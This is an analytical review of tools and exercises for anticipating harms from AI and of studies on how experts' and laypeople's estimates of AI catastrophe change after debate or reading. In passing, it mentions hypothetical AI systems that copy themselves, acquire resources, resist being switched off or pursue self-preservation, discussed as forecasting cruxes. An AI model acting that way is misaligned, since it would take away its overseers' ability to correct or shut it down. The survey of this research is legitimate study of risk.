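BLIP always came last, when participants had already used up their most obvious ideas, so its result is better than it looks. But participants could also take consequences straight from the cards, and the count does not separate these from the ones they thought of themselves. Some cards did prompt new thoughts. After reading that people rely on machines for tasks they could do themselves, one participant realized they had started speaking differently so that voice assistants would understand.

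In Pang's second study, six researchers searched BLIP for articles relevant to their own projects and bookmarked an average of 7.67 in about 13 minutes. One researcher, who was adding users' preferences to a model, had expected no bad consequences until an article suggested that too much personalization could reduce creativity.

The trial of Farsight gives the best evidence that a tool can teach people to find harms by themselves, because the researchers took the tool away before the last test. A session went like this:

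1. Each participant spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an AI feature that shortens emails, without any help.
2. The participant then had up to 25 minutes to list harms from a feature that detects toxic text. At random, 14 people used Farsight, 14 used a simpler version without the tree, and 14 used a written guide that combined two existing methods.
3. Finally, everyone spent up to ten minutes listing harms from a feature that summarizes articles, again without help.

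People who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more. Both increases were statistically significant. People who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer.

Participants also changed how they searched for harms. At first, most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started by asking who would use the feature and for what. This happened in all three groups, so the written guide changed people's approach without giving them longer lists. One possible reason the lists didn't get longer, according to *Farsight*, is that the guide was tiring and left three people with less energy for the last task.

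The last task was deliberately similar to the first and came straight after participants used the tool, so the trial doesn't show whether the skill lasts or carries over to a very different system. While using the tools, participants listed about four more harms with Farsight than with the guide. That figure includes harms that the language model wrote and the participant accepted, so the gain of two or three in the unaided task is a better measure of what people learned.

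AHA! used GPT-3, BLIP used GPT-3.5 and Farsight used PaLM 2, all far less capable than current models. A current model would probably produce a better list of harms. It is harder to predict whether people would learn more from it, since they might accept a good list without thinking further.

### Surprising stories and extra time

Nahar's team tried to hold the attention of developers who were not already interested in harms from AI. Their software generates concrete, surprising stories about severe harms that the user's own project could cause. In one example, an AI system that schedules elevator repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible elevator because hardly anyone uses it. The elevator breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it.

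Twenty-nine practitioners listed harms from their own projects, first without stories and then with two stories on the screen. The researchers randomly assigned each person either "sticky" stories or plainer ones generated by the same kind of model.

| Second task | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm not listed in the first task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

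The averages imply groups of 13 and 16 people. The group with plain stories added about 4 new categories in total, and the group with sticky stories added about 22, a large difference for such a small trial. But people with sticky stories also spent twice as long on the task. They took about 7.2 minutes per harm, compared with 6.3 for people with plain stories, so the sticky stories did not make the search faster.

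Nahar and colleagues wanted to keep people at the task, which is useful if developers would otherwise give up after five minutes. To find out whether the stories also give people better ideas, researchers would have to make a group with plain stories work for 16 minutes too.

The same stories could have a worse effect on risk estimates. A language model rated 99% of the sticky stories severe and 78% surprising, compared with 68% and 35% of the plain ones. The sticky stories were slightly less relevant to the user's project (89% against 98%). Because of the availability heuristic, developers might finish with a better list of harms but an exaggerated idea of how likely each one is. The trial measured time, numbers of harms and signs of reflection, so it can't show whether this happened.

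### From a list of harms to a likelihood

The results from AHA! show why the harms that come up most often should not be treated as the most likely. People and GPT-3 produced more financial harms for the hiring and loan systems when the stories mentioned financial trouble. Describing repeated errors instead of a single error did not significantly change the mix of harms, though Buçinca's team thinks the difference in wording may have been too slight for readers to notice. Every story also assumed that the system had already made a mistake and that somebody would suffer, so the answers contain no information about how often this would happen.

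Votes have the same weakness. In *ECHO* (2025), online workers and a language model read stories about AI systems and choose up to two harms for each from a fixed list. The software usually keeps the harms chosen by at least half. This can show which harms most readers notice, but nobody can add a type of harm missing from the list, and voting discards anything that only one careful reader spotted. Readers can also agree completely about what would go wrong in a story that is very unlikely to come true.

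In the Farsight study, seven raters, four of them authors of the paper, scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced them. The participants were not asked to judge likelihood. Three raters scored each harm, and the average scores did not differ significantly between the tools. *Farsight* takes this as a sign that people listed more harms of the same quality.

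However, the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, when one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, the three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. Scores this inconsistent could easily hide a real difference in quality, in either direction.

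Farsight's warning symbol is also a kind of risk estimate, because it becomes more alarming when more past incidents resemble the user's instructions. The designers describe it as a rough substitute for a measure of risk. Because it depends on what journalists and volunteers chose to record, it might give no warning about a dangerous new use of AI with no history of incidents, and a strong one about a fairly safe use that newspapers often write about.

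RiskLens comes closest to recording people's judgements before and after. Each of its 21 participants chose a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks, then explored the incidents and revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness, rigor and confidence. But people who spend an hour improving a plan will probably think it has improved, and the study had no control group to account for this. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the recommendations.

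The software also logged people's changes to the likelihood ratings. One participant first listed bias, misinformation and job displacement from intuition, then concluded that "these are real cases, so I should adjust my scores". A real case proves that a failure can happen, but to estimate how likely it is, the participant would also need to know how many similar products had run without that failure.

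RiskLens does not provide a failure rate. Its 2,034 incidents equal 19% of its 10,443 products in number, but the products come from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products, while the incidents come from a separate collection that covers AI systems of all kinds. The likelihood ratings express how plausible a similar failure is, without a date or an exact definition of the event, so nobody could later score them.

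Recorded incidents can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. For example, one participant pointed out that a privacy failure would not apply to a company whose users had given informed consent. Tang's team argues that people learn something useful when they find a safeguard that would stop an old failure from recurring.

The RiskLens data could also support a forecasting test. The researchers trained their ranking model on data up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months. GPT-4o preferred the model's choice of incident to a simpler method's choice 85.3% of the time. However, GPT-4o had also provided the ratings used for training, and it judged whether an incident was relevant, not whether anything similar happened later. Using the same dates, researchers could ask people to estimate the probability that each of several hundred older products would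 appear in a new incident report within twenty months. Half the participants would use RiskLens, and the other half would see only the product descriptions. Incident reports miss many failures, but they would give both groups the same outcomes to predict.

### Games about advanced AI

Scenario games let people react to one another's decisions, which a list of harms cannot do. In *Intelligence Rising*, a team that keeps its research secret may find that its rivals have done the same. In RAND's exercise, officials have to respond to a cyberattack before they know that AI agents are behind it. Such games can uncover coordination problems that a developer working alone would have little reason to think of.

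The share of these games that end badly is very weak evidence of how likely a bad outcome is in reality, because facilitators or a script shape the result. Players may also take more chances than real leaders would, since nobody gets hurt.

RAND's notetakers record the issues players argued over and the plans they wished they had, which helps in deciding what to prepare. The records would also provide evidence about players' estimates if organizers asked for forecasts before each session. Players could give the probability that a team will report an accident to its rivals, or that the officials will agree on a response within an hour. Over twenty sessions, the organizers could score these forecasts and see whether experienced players make better ones. Good scores would show that people had learned to predict how others behave in the game, but real officials might behave differently.

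Organizers could also ask players, before and after the game, to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. To separate the effect of playing from the effect of the briefing, they would need a comparison group that reads the same material but doesn't play. Even then, they would learn only whether the game changed people's estimates, not whether the estimates became more accurate, because there is no outcome to check them against.

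A workshop can keep its scenarios closer to the evidence by starting from real incidents. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) propose taking recorded AI incidents and imagining plausible ways each could have been worse. In one of their cases, a fraudster cloned the voice of a company's chief executive and obtained about $243,000. Workshop participants could ask what would have happened if the same person had called fifty companies that morning. Because the original fraud happened, they would only have to judge the likelihood of the steps they added.

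### Preparation as the aim

Organizers can reply that they are trying to prepare people, not to forecast. GO-Science draws this distinction for its workshops. Aliman and colleagues likewise say that a record of past AI failures can't predict the future, because people will invent new kinds of misuse and make new kinds of mistakes. They see such a record as valuable but incomplete preparation.

By that standard, the exercises should lead people to change their plans, and there are some signs that they do. In the Farsight trial, participants suggested letting people appeal when the toxicity detector removed their posts, or having a human check its decisions. Other participants felt anxious because the tool showed them harms they could do nothing about. In BLIP's second study, three of the six researchers said they would use it for future projects. The other three were neutral, and some thought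 social consequences were outside their job.

A team doesn't need an exact probability to prepare for a harm when the remedy is easy to put in place. An appeals process may be worth having whether a detector wrongly removes one post in a hundred or one in a thousand. Probabilities matter much more when the remedy is difficult or means giving up the project. *Farsight* gives an invented example of a teacher who wants AI feedback on her students' essays. After reading about possible harms, she decides that they outweigh the convenience and abandons the idea. To make that decision, she needs some view of how likely the harms are, but the tool only describes them.

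Suppose a company identifies a harm that would cost it $1 million and that it could prevent for $50,000. If the harm has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is $10,000, so prevention costs more than it saves. If the team hears a vivid story and comes to believe the chance is 10%, the expected loss appears to be $100,000 and prevention seems worthwhile. The team might then spend the money and leave a duller but more probable fault unrepaired. Asking someone who did not write or hear the story to estimate the probability would reduce that danger.

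## How estimates of AI catastrophe move after debate and reading

Four studies recorded people's views of AI risk before and after they encountered new arguments or scenarios. None of them tested a pre-mortem, a red team or a scenario workshop, but nearly all participants heard or read about ways AI could cause a disaster. In two of the studies, people with opposing views argued for weeks or months. Of the other two, one gave participants a few minutes of reading and the other an evening talk.

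### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. They first made forecasts in private, then joined teams, exchanged arguments in writing and revised their forecasts. Cash prizes went to the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful.

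Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organizers rewarded accuracy on such questions indirectly. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*), the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, gave the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

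| | Private estimates at the start | Final estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' estimate divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates roughly halved in percentage points, but only because the experts lowered theirs. The superforecasters also lowered theirs, which moved them away from the experts. Karger puts little weight on the narrowing, partly because news about AI safety during those months could have reassured the experts.

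Dropouts from the tournament could also have affected the medians. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because forecasts about the distant future carry little risk of embarrassment. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. These people also overestimated other participants' long-run estimates.

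Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. Karger describes an exchange in which an expert relied on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. In other exchanges, someone would point out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate would revise a forecast.

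Experts may give higher estimates because they know of more ways for things to go wrong. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers this explanation, but points out that the tournament's final forecasts came after the two groups had exchanged arguments. Hadshar's summary of the teams' discussions lists engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and tiny robots as possible means of extinction, along with replies such as the difficulty of reaching people in remote places. The superforecasters could read about all these causes, and their final estimate was still slightly lower than their first.

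*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* instead favors the view that the experts were too pessimistic, because people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to become experts on them and may never get feedback that corrects their pessimism. But selection could also have skewed the sample in other ways. Karger says that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks.

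### Eight weeks with the other side

Some critics thought the superforecasters had not had enough time to absorb the case for AI risk, so the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in detail. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

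The 22 participants formed two groups of 11, the "skeptics" and the "concerned". The skeptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The organizers expected everyone in the concerned group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They found many of these people through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

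Skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarize that person's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

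| | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' estimates did not move in any clear direction, as their median rose slightly while their average fell. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Three of the six cited the public and political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to discuss regulation, so these people might have changed their estimates without joining the project.

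Each group could list the other's main arguments, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the remaining gap. The skeptics thought extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning without real examples. A concerned participant summed up one of the skeptics' objections by writing that a story of how a catastrophe could happen is "not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast".

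Adversarial collaborations often change neither side's beliefs much. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### What would have changed their minds

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Most of the promising ones would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about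 5%.

That average includes a large possible change. Karger says the skeptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1% if the tests found these abilities, but they gave that finding only about a 1% chance. To be consistent, they would otherwise have to drop to about 0.09%, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is about 0.1%. A consistent skeptic who starts at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of rising to 1%. The small expected change therefore does not mean the skeptics would ignore strong evidence.

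The groups agreed more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically important mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic didn't expect this until 2450.

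The two sides also differed over how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments made on a popular podcast, likewise concludes that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they expect different causes and effects, not because of different moral values. If so, adding scenarios to the list would do little to bring the two sides together. They would learn more by finding the step in a scenario that one side thinks likely and the other thinks nearly impossible.

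### A short text and an evening talk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received answers from 111, mostly academic AI researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale. The survey software then randomly gave each of them one of four texts:

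- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals;
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which concentrates on other technologies;
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future;
- a news article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the control.

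Afterwards, participants rated the nine statements again. They became slightly more worried on average, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario had much the same effect as the control. Field did not ask for the probability of a catastrophe, so the experiment shows changes in attitudes rather than in risk estimates.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups this small, a comparison of final ratings could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, roughly one point on the five-point scale. It would probably have missed the effect of a text that moved experts by a quarter of a point.

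A livelier event produced larger changes. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event.

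People chose one of seven probability ranges for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody did much to restrain AI companies. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Using the midpoint of each range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Changes depended strongly on how much people said they had already known about the arguments:

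| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had known nothing at all. The familiarity groups had given similar estimates before the event, so starting near the top of the scale does not explain why none of the ten experts moved up. But the 20% of experts who moved down were just two people. If experts had the same 22% chance of moving up as those who knew a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did.

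The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and only about half of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys. Their starting estimates were far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the survey paper. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk.

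The study also had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice or sitting among worried people. Participants rated their prior familiarity with the topic only after the event. Those who were surprised by the talk might have concluded that they had known only "a little" beforehand, while those who heard nothing surprising might have rated themselves higher. That would make newcomers' estimates seem easier to change than they were.

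### New information, vividness or fixed views

The Harvard newcomers may have changed their estimates because they learned something. Someone hearing for the first time why an AI system might resist being switched off has a reason to reconsider that someone who has known the argument for years lacks. If so, both groups responded sensibly.

Field's results fit this explanation less well. Of his participants, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Field suggests that some experts doubt AI risk because they don't know the research on it. If so, an introduction to that research should have changed their views, but it had little effect. However, a few minutes of reading may be too little to test this, and people who build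 AI systems may have had their own reasons to reject what they read.

Vividness could also explain the Harvard shift. In Carroll's election experiment, students who imagined a candidate winning came to think it more likely without learning anything about the voters. An hour spent thinking about human extinction might have a similar effect. Kestin and Soares think people really did update their beliefs, because those whose estimates changed also tended to become more confident. But a vivid story could also raise confidence, so this finding does not rule out vividness.

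In Field's experiment the vivid text had no clear advantage, and one participant complained that the reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". To test whether the arguments or the drama change people's estimates, researchers could randomly assign newcomers to a dramatic or a plain version of the same arguments and ask for their estimates again three months later. If both versions changed estimates equally and the change lasted, the arguments would be the more likely cause.

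People with long-standing views may resist changing them. This would fit the results of both the tournament and the collaboration, but the collaboration's results overstate how stubborn people are in general. Its organizers chose skeptics whose tournament estimates had been below 1% and opponents they expected to give high estimates, so anyone the earlier debate had moved to a middling estimate would not have qualified.

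Eight weeks of argument had little effect on the concerned participants, but three of them lowered their estimates when politicians and the public took AI risk more seriously than they had expected. The skeptics similarly said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

It is also unclear how much newcomers' estimates mean. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower, although nobody had told them anything new about AI.

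The examples may have helped people express how unlikely they thought extinction was, or they may have pulled their answers down. Karger says that when the researchers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number that remained. He had not yet tried this with experts or superforecasters. If a list of unrelated numbers can change the public's estimates this much, a 12-point rise after a talk is weak evidence of what newcomers had come to believe.

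### How accurate the forecasters were about AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the two groups' forecasts with what happened. Both had badly underestimated AI. On three standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, they had given these probabilities to the results that AI systems achieved:

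| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Superforecasters had expected an AI system to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030. The experts were clearly closer on AI, but they were further off on some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts may have been closer on AI partly because experts tend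 to expect rapid progress in their own fields.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, forecasting no change and extending current trends. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about catastrophe. The correlations were all close to zero. This may be because people who disagreed sharply about extinction had often made similar short-run forecasts, so their accuracy differed little.

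Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, point toward lower risk but are weaker evidence. In Hadshar's figures, the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Hadshar warns that the superforecasters scored well because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so they may know each other's opinions without knowing more about AI.

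### Why faster progress does not settle the matter

An estimate of AI catastrophe combines at least two judgments: how likely very powerful AI is to arrive within the forecast period, and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. Someone could be wrong about the first and still be right about the second.

In a survey after the tournament, the institute told forecasters to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or something equally transformative, would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

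Suppose one person held the superforecasters' median views, which put the chance of extinction at 0.225% overall and 1% if such AI arrives by 2070, and thought extinction impossible without it. That person must have given the AI a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, since 0.225 × 1% = 0.225%. If the surprising progress since 2022 raises that chance to 60%, the extinction estimate should rise to 0.6%. Even certainty that the AI will arrive would raise it only to 1%, half the experts' estimate, which didn't assume arrival. By the superforecasters' own reasoning, their estimate was probably too low, but misjudging the pace of progress explains only part of their disagreement with the experts.

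The 1% estimate may also need to change. If AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2069, there are more years for something to go wrong before 2100 and fewer years for safety research beforehand. A forecaster who has repeatedly been surprised by progress might also doubt their other beliefs about AI. But fast progress can lead governments to act sooner, which is why some concerned participants lowered their estimates in 2023. Test scores and a mathematics medal don't show whether faster progress raises or lowers the risk overall.

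The four AI results are also closely related, since they all resulted from advances in the same kind of language model, and they are far too few to show how well anyone judges rare disasters. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts will have better judged how quickly AI would advance, but the two groups could still disagree about how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe.
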